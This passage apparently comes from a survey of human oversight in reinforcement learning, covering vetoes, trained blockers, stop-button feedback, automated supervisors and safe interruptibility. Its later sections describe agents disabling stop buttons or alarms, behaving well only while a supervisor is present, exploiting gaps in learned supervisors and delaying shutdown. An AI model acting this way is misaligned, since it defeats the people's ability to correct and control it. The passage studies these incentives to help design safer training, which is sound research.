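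In the second task, vetoes were used to speed up learning. A taxi on a 10-by-10 grid had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. The program blocked every attempt to drop the passenger anywhere else and gave a penalty of 0.01, so the agent never had to explore the many situations that follow a wrong drop-off. Q-learning earned substantially more reward with these vetoes. R-MAX, an algorithm that systematically explores unfamiliar states and actions, solved the task after a small number of episodes.

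### Vetoes based on rough estimates

Both test programs knew exactly which actions to block. A person may have only a rough idea of how good each action is, and Abel and colleagues give a rule for this case. Let Q*(s, a) be the true value of an action if the agent plays perfectly afterwards, and let Q_H(s, a) be the human's estimate, which is never wrong by more than β. The program keeps an action a if

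Q_H(s, a) ≥ max Q_H(s, a′) − 2β

and blocks it otherwise. In other words, it keeps every action within 2β of the one the human rates highest.

This rule never blocks the best action. Call the truly best action a* and the human's favourite b. Then

Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − β ≥ Q*(s, b) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2β

The first and last steps hold because no estimate is wrong by more than β, and the middle step holds because a* is at least as good as b. So a* is within 2β of the favourite and survives.

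An action that survives can't be very bad either. For any action a that the program keeps,

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − β ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 3β ≥ Q_H(s, a*) − 3β ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β

The second step uses the rule, and the third holds because the human rates b at least as high as a*. So every action the program keeps is at most 4β worse than the best one.

When a catastrophe is far worse than any other outcome, a human needs only very rough estimates to block the action that causes it. In b1, going right into the lava is 200.656 worse than going up. A human whose estimates are wrong by as much as 50 would still always block that move, because the difference is greater than 4 × 50 = 200. Small risks are harder to exclude, because Q averages over possible outcomes. With β at 0.05, the program might keep a move that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in the lava, since that risk lowers the move's value by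 only about 0.2.

Abel and colleagues also state that the value of the agent's whole policy is always within 4β of the best policy's value. This does not follow, because the 4β limit applies when the agent takes one poor action and then follows the best policy, but an agent may choose a poor action at every step.

Consider an environment with a single state and two buttons. The first button gives a reward of 4 each time and the second gives none. With γ = 0.9, always pressing the first button is worth 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. Pressing the second button once and the first ever after is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36. If β is 1 and the human estimates these values as 39 and 37, the estimates differ by 2β, so the program keeps both buttons. Pressing the second button once loses only 4, but an agent that always presses it gets a return of 0, which is 40 less than the best policy.

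The general limit comes from adding up the losses. If the action at step t is worth loss_t less than the best action in that state, the policy falls short of the best one by

loss₀ + γ loss₁ + γ² loss₂ + … ≤ 4β / (1 − γ)

on average. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9 the limit is 40, which the two buttons reach exactly, and with γ = 0.99 it is 400. The rule can rule out a single disastrous step, but it cannot stop an agent from losing a little on every step.

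### Training a blocker

A list of forbidden state-action pairs is practical only if there are few states. An agent that sees through a camera hardly ever gets the same image twice, so a stored veto would almost never apply again. Abel and colleagues suggested training a classifier on the human's decisions instead, and Saunders and colleagues tested the idea on three Atari games.

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. They slowed the games down, watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked catastrophic actions. The program stored each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the overseer had blocked it, and a neural network called the blocker learned to predict the labels. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless veto, the researchers could first set the blocker to veto any action that seemed even slightly likely to be catastrophic, then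 loosen the setting until the agent could learn the game. The games then ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours, with the blocker vetoing actions in place of the overseers.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
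| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 without oversight |

The agents still learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. A blocker can therefore be reused as a safety device for other agents, at least when the danger is as simple as entering a strip of the screen.

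In Road Runner, the blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 50, but at the remaining rate a run of ten million frames would still contain about a thousand deaths. With an earlier version of the blocker, deaths were rare for a long time, then rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight once the agent reached situations unlike those the blocker had learned from. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

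### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the blocker could be removed once large penalties had taught an agent not to propose catastrophic actions. Their agents had human protection at first and afterwards received the penalty without the block. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm limited every reward to between −1 and +1, which made such a penalty impossible.

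These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without any oversight, but they never stopped causing them. To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still proposed a catastrophic action while the blocker was protecting it. They tried this with learning switched on and off, and with the agent either choosing at random according to its policy or always taking its most likely action:

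| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On | 0.012 |
| Most likely action | On | 0.079 |
| Random | Off | 0.003 |
| Most likely action | Off | 0 |

Switching off learning helped, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. This points to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it learns new things. A good player rarely comes near the forbidden zone, so its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty, and updates meant for other situations also change its behaviour there. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action near the zone varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Without a block, the agent has to cause a catastrophe occasionally to relearn that it is bad.

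Other agents do keep a rule after the protection ends. In an experiment from *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), an agent had to reach goals without entering a danger zone. During training, the researchers blocked moves into the zone, used a learning signal to discourage them, or did both. After they switched off every intervention, agents trained with the paper's method still took routes around the zone. The paper states that this is not a formal guarantee. The Pong agent's lapses came from continued learning, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment needs a permanent blocker more than one whose policy no longer changes.

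### The cost in human hours

A blocker needs examples of catastrophic proposals, and the overseer has to sit through everything the agent does in between. Saunders and colleagues estimate the total time as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time the human needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

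0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The figure is low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid the zone, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the overseers had started with an agent this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

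without a break, which is more than 330 working days of eight hours. The better an agent already behaves, the more a blocker for its remaining mistakes costs to train.

Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time to oversee. In all three games the catastrophes could happen from the start. But in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room that has a ledge to fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing that much play would take a person at least a year.

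The factor t is the hardest of the three to reduce, since a person needs at least a tenth of a second per observation. N would fall if blockers could learn from fewer examples, perhaps with the overseer explaining what made an action catastrophic. ρ would fall if the agent sought out catastrophes early on, while someone was there to block them.

### Dangers that must be foreseen

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that an agent can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the overseer could wait until the paddle was about to enter the forbidden zone and then send it upwards. By contrast, a lost point may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the loss is obvious, no move can prevent it.

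Abel and colleagues give the example of a car with momentum. If it brakes at 5 m/s², a car travelling at 5 m/s stops within 2.5 metres, but one travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres. If the overseer takes a second to react, the faster car travels another 20 metres before it starts braking. The overseer therefore has to start reacting at least 60 metres before the obstacle, when the car may still look safe.

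The slippery floor at c2 causes the same difficulty on the grid. An agent that slides from c2 into the lava never proposed to go down, so the trainer has nothing to veto at c2. The trainer has to block the step from b2 to c2 instead, even though most such steps end well. To do this, the trainer must understand the environment better than a veto at the edge of the lava would require. The blocker's task is also harder, because it must learn to detect danger in states that look harmless.

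Some machines need skill to stop safely. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains a separate policy that brings a humanoid robot to rest after a stop command, whatever task the robot was doing. A second component estimates whether the robot can still stop safely from its current state. A person with an emergency button could hardly judge this by eye, since the estimate uses how the robot's body is tilting and turning and the positions and speeds of all its joints except those in the arms.

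### Watching only part of the training

One way to save time is to collect better examples. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, used an agent that learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. A human blocked its dangerous moves for up to 1,000 steps, and then a blocker took over. The researchers compared this blocker with one that had learned from the moves of an ordinary model-free agent, on a small island surrounded by water:

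| Labelled steps | Dangerous moves caught: planning agent | Dangerous moves caught: model-free agent | Correct share of all blocks: planning agent | Correct share of all blocks: model-free agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 69% | 53% |
| 750 | 92% | 100% | 80% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 96% | 81% | 70% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% |

Both blockers caught nearly every dangerous move, and the planning agent's data mainly reduced needless blocks. With blockers trained on 1,000 steps, the planning agent fell into the water 22 times during training and the model-free agent 157 times. On an even smaller grid with fire, the numbers were 7 and 54. The 22 falls happened even though the blocker had caught every dangerous move in a separate test, so a perfect score on a limited set of examples is weak evidence of how well the blocker will work during the rest of training.

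The agent can also ask for help. In Frye and Feige's *PARENTING* (2019), the agent pauses in unfamiliar surroundings, offers two possible actions and lets the human choose one, reject both or accept either. If it has already asked f times in similar surroundings, it asks again with probability p^f. With p = 0.5, it always asks the first time, then half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks 90 percent of the time after ten questions.

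On the grid, an agent in b1 might ask whether to go up or left. With p = 0.5, it then has an even chance of acting without approval on its next visit, even though nobody has told it anything about going right. The choice of p therefore determines how much of the danger the human sees. Frye and Feige used a program with perfect judgement in place of the human. Saunders and colleagues had already required that, for every new kind of catastrophe, the algorithm in any such scheme either block the action itself or make sure that a person is watching.

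*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) also saves labour by looking for novelty, but it has the evaluator judge whole trajectories. The evaluator sees only trajectories that differ from earlier ones, and the questions stop when no new ones appear. In many of the simulated tasks, the resulting agents performed nearly as well as agents given the true cost of unsafe behaviour. Because the evaluator judges a trajectory after it has happened, the first accident of each kind still occurs.

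### Learning from the stop button

An overseer who presses a stop button gives even less information than one who vetoes an action. The stop does not say which action was wrong or what lay ahead. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of the overseer to work backwards from stops to dangers. If c(s, a) is the danger of an action, the model gives the chance of a stop as

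P(stop) = 1 − exp(−αD)

D = the expected value of c(s₀, a₀) + ηc(s₁, a₁) + η²c(s₂, a₂) + …

D adds up the danger on the agent's expected path from its current state. The number η, between 0 and 1, describes how far ahead the overseer looks. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023) calls α the overseer's "worriedness".

Suppose the agent is heading for a single action with a danger of 1, and α is 1. The model gives these chances of a stop at a single moment:

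| Steps until the danger | Short-sighted overseer, η = 0.8 | Far-sighted overseer, η = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 62% |
| 5 | 28% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 49% |

A stop from the short-sighted overseer indicates a nearby danger, while a stop from the far-sighted overseer could indicate one 20 steps away. The agent records the states in which it was and was not stopped, along with the policy it was following. It uses Bayes' rule to estimate c, then maximises the task's reward minus the estimated danger.

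In the experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal among five hazards. It had already learned to reach the goal but had no information about the hazards. After 100 rounds of stop-feedback, it earned about five times the total reward of the best agent trained without this feedback. Hitting a hazard sent an agent back to the start, so avoiding hazards also meant reaching the goal more often. The result is a best case because the overseer was a program that followed exactly the formula the agent assumed.

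Poletti and colleagues also showed nine videos of an agent to 100 volunteers and asked whether and when they would stop it. They compared the answers for four of the videos with the formula's predictions. For three of the four, some value of η gave a stopping time close to that of the typical volunteer. The researchers could pick the best value for each video afterwards, which makes the fit less impressive.

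Subtracting danger from reward also means that an agent will act against the overseer's objection if it expects enough reward, as the agent did when it took the short route across the slippery floor.

### Judging imagined behaviour

With all these methods, the human can respond only once the agent approaches a danger or at least proposes a dangerous action. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation), which shows the human imagined behaviour instead. A program first learns a model of the environment from recorded behaviour and uses it to generate imaginary trajectories. The human labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and a second model learns to predict those labels. An agent acts in the real environment only after the human is satisfied, and it plans its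 moves with both models.

The program generates four kinds of imagined behaviour:

- Behaviour it is unsure how to rate, because the answer will teach it most.
- Behaviour it rates highly, so that the human can catch errors an agent would exploit.
- Behaviour it rates as bad, which supplies examples of danger that a sensible agent would seldom produce.
- Behaviour unlike anything the human has labelled before.

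One test took place on a square with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right, with a program supplying all the labels in place of a human. The agent started near the goal during training and near the trap in the final test. Methods that collected labels only for real behaviour never learned about the trap, because the agent had no reason to go there during training, and the resulting agents failed 75 percent of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

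Reddy and colleagues trained their environment model on random movement, which can itself be unsafe. They argue that one model can serve many later tasks, so any accidents would at least not recur with each task, and that recordings of careful experts could replace the random movement. Leike and Reddy (2019) add in their summary of the work, *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, that a good model may be hard to obtain for complicated visual scenes.

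Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors in a three-dimensional environment. An agent with a first-person view had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours carefully exploring the platform, producing about ten million frames for training a model of the environment. In two further sessions, of eight hours and two hours, contractors judged short clips generated by the model. They drew a curve for each clip that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge.

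The curve rewarded being close to an apple, so the agent would have earned the most by walking up to one and staying there, like the agent that hovers beside the goal to collect praise. Rahtz and colleagues prevented this by programming a bonus of 100 for eating an apple.

Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. When the researchers retrained the agent without the recordings that contained a fall, it was about as safe as before, so it can learn to avoid falls without examples of them. The ReQueST agent collected two apples on average, while the ordinary agent eventually collected all three.

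In a second scene, the distance between two blocks determined the agent's reward. The ordinary agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a permanently high reward, and hardly did the task. The ReQueST agent had learned from the contractors that touching the blocks was unsafe, and it was the only one that could do the task.

The method moves the risk from the agent to the people who explore first, so it suits places where people can move about safely. Rahtz and colleagues point out that it relies on warning signs before an accident. A person can mark a position near a cliff as bad before anyone falls, but a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it opens its gripper. The method also fails if people cannot recognise the danger in the clip they are shown.

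### Automated supervisors

In robotics, recent work tries to replace the person at the controls during training. AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, imitates what the trainer does in HIL-SERL, where the robot also learns from the data of each takeover. A person demonstrates the task once and marks two points on the recorded path: a safe place to retreat to, and a place where the robot is in firm contact with its target. Three rules then govern the training:

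- If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the path, the program guides it back, but never to a part it has already passed.
- If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the target, the program moves it to the safe point and replays the demonstration from there to the point of contact.
- Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening altogether.

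The robots learned six tasks, with 50 successes in 50 trials on each. These are the training times that AutoSERL and HIL-SERL needed to reach that level:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
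| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

With the same training time as AutoSERL, a robot that had 20 demonstrations but no interventions succeeded in 40 percent of USB trials, 12 percent of correction tape trials and none of the trials on the other tasks. The rules depend on one another. Without the retreat to the safe point, the robot did worse than with no interventions at all, because the first rule could steer it into positions where it got stuck. Without the rule that ends the interventions, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined.

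AutoSERL does not model danger. It keeps the robot away from obstacles only because the demonstrator avoided them, and it cannot recover from a failure that the single recorded demonstration does not cover. A person still judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, replaces the fixed rules with a learned supervisor. At each decision point, the supervisor chooses what controls the robot: the policy in training, a controller that steers towards a successful demonstration, or a task-specific program that locates objects and plans movements and grasps. It learns from the results which choice works and receives a small penalty for using either kind of help. At regular intervals, it must let the policy act without help for a while so that it can detect when the policy has improved. A human can override everything.

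The researchers tested four methods on five tasks, including wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. UniIntervene is an earlier version whose supervisor stops learning before the robot's training begins:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

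AutoSERL's perfect record did not carry over to these tasks. In one, the robot had to move a ring, and when its gripper closed on nothing, AutoSERL led it back to the demonstrated path and let it continue without the ring. The newer system, *UniIntervene++*, opened the gripper and tried again. Its developers made this comparison, and much of its advantage depends on a program written for each task. When they removed that program on two tasks, success fell to zero on both.

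Even with the supervisor, the robot still depended on automatic help or human control for 56 percent of the steps during training. It became more independent as it improved, and on the ring task the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent.

The low figure for human control also counts only the steps on which a person was steering. The ring task took 82,000 steps, or 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3 percent of them, about 24 seconds. Most of these takeovers came early in training, when the inexperienced policy could move into unsafe states and someone had to be ready to notice.

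## What an agent learns from being overruled

When a trainer vetoes a move or takes the controls, the environment receives an action that the agent did not choose. What the agent learns from the result depends on its algorithm. It may keep proposing the blocked action indefinitely. It may change its behaviour until the trainer has no reason to step in. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), for example, a program corrected a driving agent heavily at first and much less later in training. The agent may also learn to avoid supervision, such as by disabling a stop button. It can learn this without understanding what a trainer is, as long as it earns more reward when the button doesn't work.

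### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it receives nothing. This lowers the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The robot did nothing wrong outside, and its owner still wants the boxes brought in, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning.

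Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns. It should learn to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke interruptions.

To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in its environment. Let I(s) be the probability that someone calls for an interruption in state s, let π_INT be the policy the agent must follow while interrupted, such as standing still, and let θ be the probability that the agent obeys. The agent then chooses action a with probability

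θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + [1 − θ I(s)] π(a | s)

In the agent's data, standing still looks like the agent's own decision. Whether this is enough depends on how the algorithm learns from actions its policy would not have chosen.

### Which action enters the update

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the idea to any situation in which the executed action may differ from the chosen one. It adds a function, P(a | π, s), to the usual description of an environment. This is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can represent a takeover, a veto, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

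Overriding a Q-learning agent's actions affects which estimates it updates and how often, but not the values they approach. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where a is the executed action, whether the agent or the trainer chose it. The maximum covers every action available in the next state s′, including any the trainer would override. Langlois and Everitt prove that the estimates approach the values of the best policy in an environment without interventions, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

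Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, uses the next executed action, a′, in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

If the trainer takes over in the next state s′, the next action a′ is the trainer's, so the value of reaching s′ depends on what the trainer usually does there. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa removes this effect by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the trainer then takes a different action.

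On the lava grid, suppose people often need to pass through c2. Four times out of five, the trainer overrides the agent there and sends it left, back to b2. The floor isn't slippery and there is no penalty. From b2, the detour through row 3 is worth 0.590. Q-learning values the step right, to c2, at 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, as if nobody ever intervened, and takes the short route. If a Sarsa agent plans to take the detour after being sent back, its value for the same step is

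0.9 × (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.531) = 0.528

This is less than 0.590, so it takes the detour and avoids the trainer.

Sarsa's value estimates account for future interventions but not for an intervention on the current choice. Suppose that in c2 the trainer overrides only proposals to go right, again four times out of five. A Sarsa agent in c2 still proposes going right, because it estimates the value of that move from the times the move was executed, which gives 0.81. But proposing to go right is worth only 0.587 on average, since the agent usually ends up back in b2. Proposing to go up, which the trainer allows, is worth 0.656.

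Some algorithms maximise total reward directly by trying different policies and keeping the one with the highest average return. Evolution strategies, for example, repeatedly vary a policy and keep the more successful variations. The rewards already include the effects of every intervention, so these algorithms favour policies that avoid the trainer's usual locations as well as policies whose proposals the trainer lets through.

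Whether it is good to ignore the trainer depends on why the trainer stepped in. If people were passing through c2, the Q-learning agent has learned the right route for when they are gone. If the trainer sent the agent back because the floor was slippery, the agent has learned nothing from the warning and will cross c2 as soon as the trainer leaves.

### The off switch and the whisky

The off-switch grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* has a narrow corridor between the agent and its goal. In half of all runs, an interruption in the corridor stops the agent for the rest of the run. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, which makes its route longer. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and a run lasts at most 100 steps. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives the route lengths as 8 steps without the button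 and 12 with it. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but walking straight to the goal scores 42 if nobody interrupts and −100 otherwise, an average of −29, while stepping on the button first always scores 38.

In another grid from the same suite, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward but makes 90 percent of the agent's later actions random. The designers want the agent to foresee this effect and walk around the bottle.

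Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both grids:

| Algorithm | Presses the button? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm behaved as the designers wanted on both grids. In each grid, something replaces the agent's chosen actions, and the algorithms differ in whether they account for this. Q-learning values the corridor as if it could always keep walking, so it treats pressing the button as a waste of steps. It also values the state after drinking the whisky as if it could still walk straight to the goal, so it treats the whisky as extra reward with no drawback. Sarsa's estimates include the stops and the stumbles, so it presses the button and avoids the whisky. In a further test, the evolution strategy learned to behave well only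 where the supervisor checked it.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by noting that Q-learning is "off-policy" and Sarsa is "on-policy". An off-policy algorithm can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas an on-policy algorithm learns the value of the policy it follows. Safe Sarsa is a counterexample, since it is on-policy and still ignores interventions. Langlois and Everitt conclude that the effect of interventions depends on the algorithm's objective. However, some Safe Sarsa runs switched between pressing the button and leaving it alone late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to the fixed learning rate.

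The designer can change these results by deciding which action the program records. Suppose a drunk Q-learning agent chooses to go right but stumbles left. If the program records "left", the agent learns that going left was a mistake and still expects to go right next time. If it records "right", the agent learns that going right often fails after drinking, so it avoids the whisky. The same change in the off-switch grid would teach the agent that walking through the corridor often fails, so it would press the button.

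To get the desired behaviour on both grids, the designer would have to record the executed action for interruptions and the chosen action for the effects of whisky. This requires knowing in advance which changes to its actions the agent should ignore. It also works only if each change depends only on the current state and the action the agent chooses there. The method therefore can't account for a supervisor who overrules the agent because of how it would behave in other states.

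### When an intervention carries a penalty

Many of the veto and takeover methods add a penalty. Abel and colleagues subtract 200 for a blocked move into the lava, and RLIF gives −1 for the action before a takeover. The program attaches the penalty to the agent's own action, so it affects even a Q-learning agent. This gives the agent a reason to avoid the trainer's intervention, which it can do by behaving well or in other ways.

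Suppose the floor at c2 is slippery after all, and the trainer takes over there four times out of five, with a penalty of 1 each time. A switch at a2, right next to the start, turns off the alarm that alerts the trainer. These are Q-learning's values for three plans from a1, leaving aside the small risk of slipping:

| Plan | Without a penalty | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short route, alarm on | 0.59 | −0.06 |
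| Detour through row 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Step on the switch, then take the short route | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The agent gains nothing by using the switch unless there is a penalty. With a penalty, using the switch is the best plan because the switch is on one of the shortest routes and so adds no moves. If reaching it added four moves, that plan would be worth only 0.39, and the agent would take the detour the trainer wanted. A larger penalty would further lower the value of the short route with the alarm on, but would not change the order of the other two plans.

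A penalty can also teach an agent to behave differently when no supervisor is present. In the absent-supervisor grid, also from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a forbidden cell lies on the shortest path, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on it only if the supervisor is there. The agent can see whether the supervisor is present. By Gallego's figures, the agent earns 17 points on the forbidden path with the supervisor present and 47 without, and it always earns 41 on the safe path. An agent that maximises its reward will therefore avoid the forbidden cell only when the supervisor is there.

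An agent can also escape penalties by ending the run early. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards partly to prevent this. If the supervisor is a trained program, the agent may find actions that the supervisor fails to recognise as dangerous. Langlois and Everitt interpret a blocker's failure in experiments by Saunders and colleagues this way.

One response is to prevent the agent from interfering with the supervisor's controls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this in its definition of interruptibility and advises developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. In the example above, this would mean putting the alarm switch where the agent can't reach it, but the agent would still have a reason to use any switch the designers had overlooked.

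### What the proofs require

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states and actions, with a separate table entry for each state-action pair. They also assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Occasional random choices don't guarantee this, because the trainer may override those too.

Orseau and Armstrong have the agent disobey some interruptions. In one version of their proof, the probability of obeying in a state is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of earlier visits to that state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent ignores one interruption in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. That may be acceptable when someone interrupts a robot to carry it in from the rain, but not when a trainer is keeping it out of lava, because the proof would require the agent to fall in repeatedly.

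A veto that always works violates the assumption. If the program records only executed actions and gives no penalty for blocked ones, the estimate for the blocked action stays at its starting value of 0. This does little harm on the lava grid, since the estimates for the safe moves soon rise above 0. But in a task where each step gives a reward of −1 and nothing earns a positive reward, every other estimate becomes negative. The blocked action then keeps the highest estimate, and the agent never stops proposing it.

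Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result, about average performance over time, for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent. They leave open whether policy-gradient methods, which many deep reinforcement learning agents use, can be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, on a small problem in which the environment tended to execute the actions the agent considered least likely. REINFORCE behaved unlike any of the other four algorithms, and they left the explanation to later work.

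### Deep networks under automatic supervision

Much of the recent work with deep networks uses safety filters, programs that replace an unsafe action with a safe one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study filters that choose the closest safe action. If the speed limit near a person is 0.3 metres per second, such a filter changes proposed speeds of 0.4 and 2.0 to 0.3. Both proposals earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that was nearly safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

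A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, here 0.1 for the slower proposal and 1.7 for the faster one, so the agent can learn which way to adjust. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents trained this way often did better in earlier work than agents with a constant penalty or none, and a later experiment with real quadrotors confirmed this. The penalty still gives the agent a reason to avoid corrections by any available means, but in these tasks the agent cannot turn the filter off.

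Without a penalty, the agent may come to depend on the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy trained without regard to its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The paper uses the same filter during and after training so that the agent can concentrate on the task. *FAITH* (2026) also leaves safety out of the task reward and lets the policy adapt to the filter's interventions. These designs are reasonable if the filter is permanent, but a human trainer usually leaves at some point, and the agent then carries out whatever it proposes.

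*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) aims to remove the safety filter after training. It warns that a critic can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter prevents their consequences. For example, if the filter always stops a robot before it hits a wall, the critic can rate driving at the wall as highly as stopping. The method therefore trains the policy only on the executed safe actions and gives more weight to those where the filter intervened.

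Interruptions can also cause trouble after the agent regains control. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained simulated drones to fly through traffic. Because the drones could see only part of the traffic at any time, they used networks with a memory, which kept updating during an override while someone else steered. When the researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, the collision rate rose by 4.6 percent, so the altered memory was itself harmful. Clearing the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse.

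They gave the network its own last proposal and a signal showing whether someone had overruled it. Across three designs, the collision rate after an override fell from 15 percent to between 4 and 6 percent. In tests with a human operator, who interrupted 40 flights for each design, interruptions spoiled about 65 percent of flights with the standard network and 21 to 25 percent with the new ones.

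The training method also affects whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions. Conrad and colleagues did not update the policy on proposals that a supervisor replaced, but the critic still learned from the rewards of the whole flight. Like Sarsa, it could therefore lower the value of states that tend to precede an interruption. This could do little to help the drones avoid overrides, because the overrides in training came at random times. Conrad and colleagues did not test whether a drone would avoid overrides if it could.

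*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues addressed the incentive to delay shutdown. They trained deep reinforcement learning agents on grids with buttons that lengthen the run. The reward encourages an agent to do well whatever the run's length and to choose each possible length equally often. The agents came close to the best possible scores on both measures. Such an agent has no preference for longer runs, but with two possible lengths, it would still delay its shutdown half the time.

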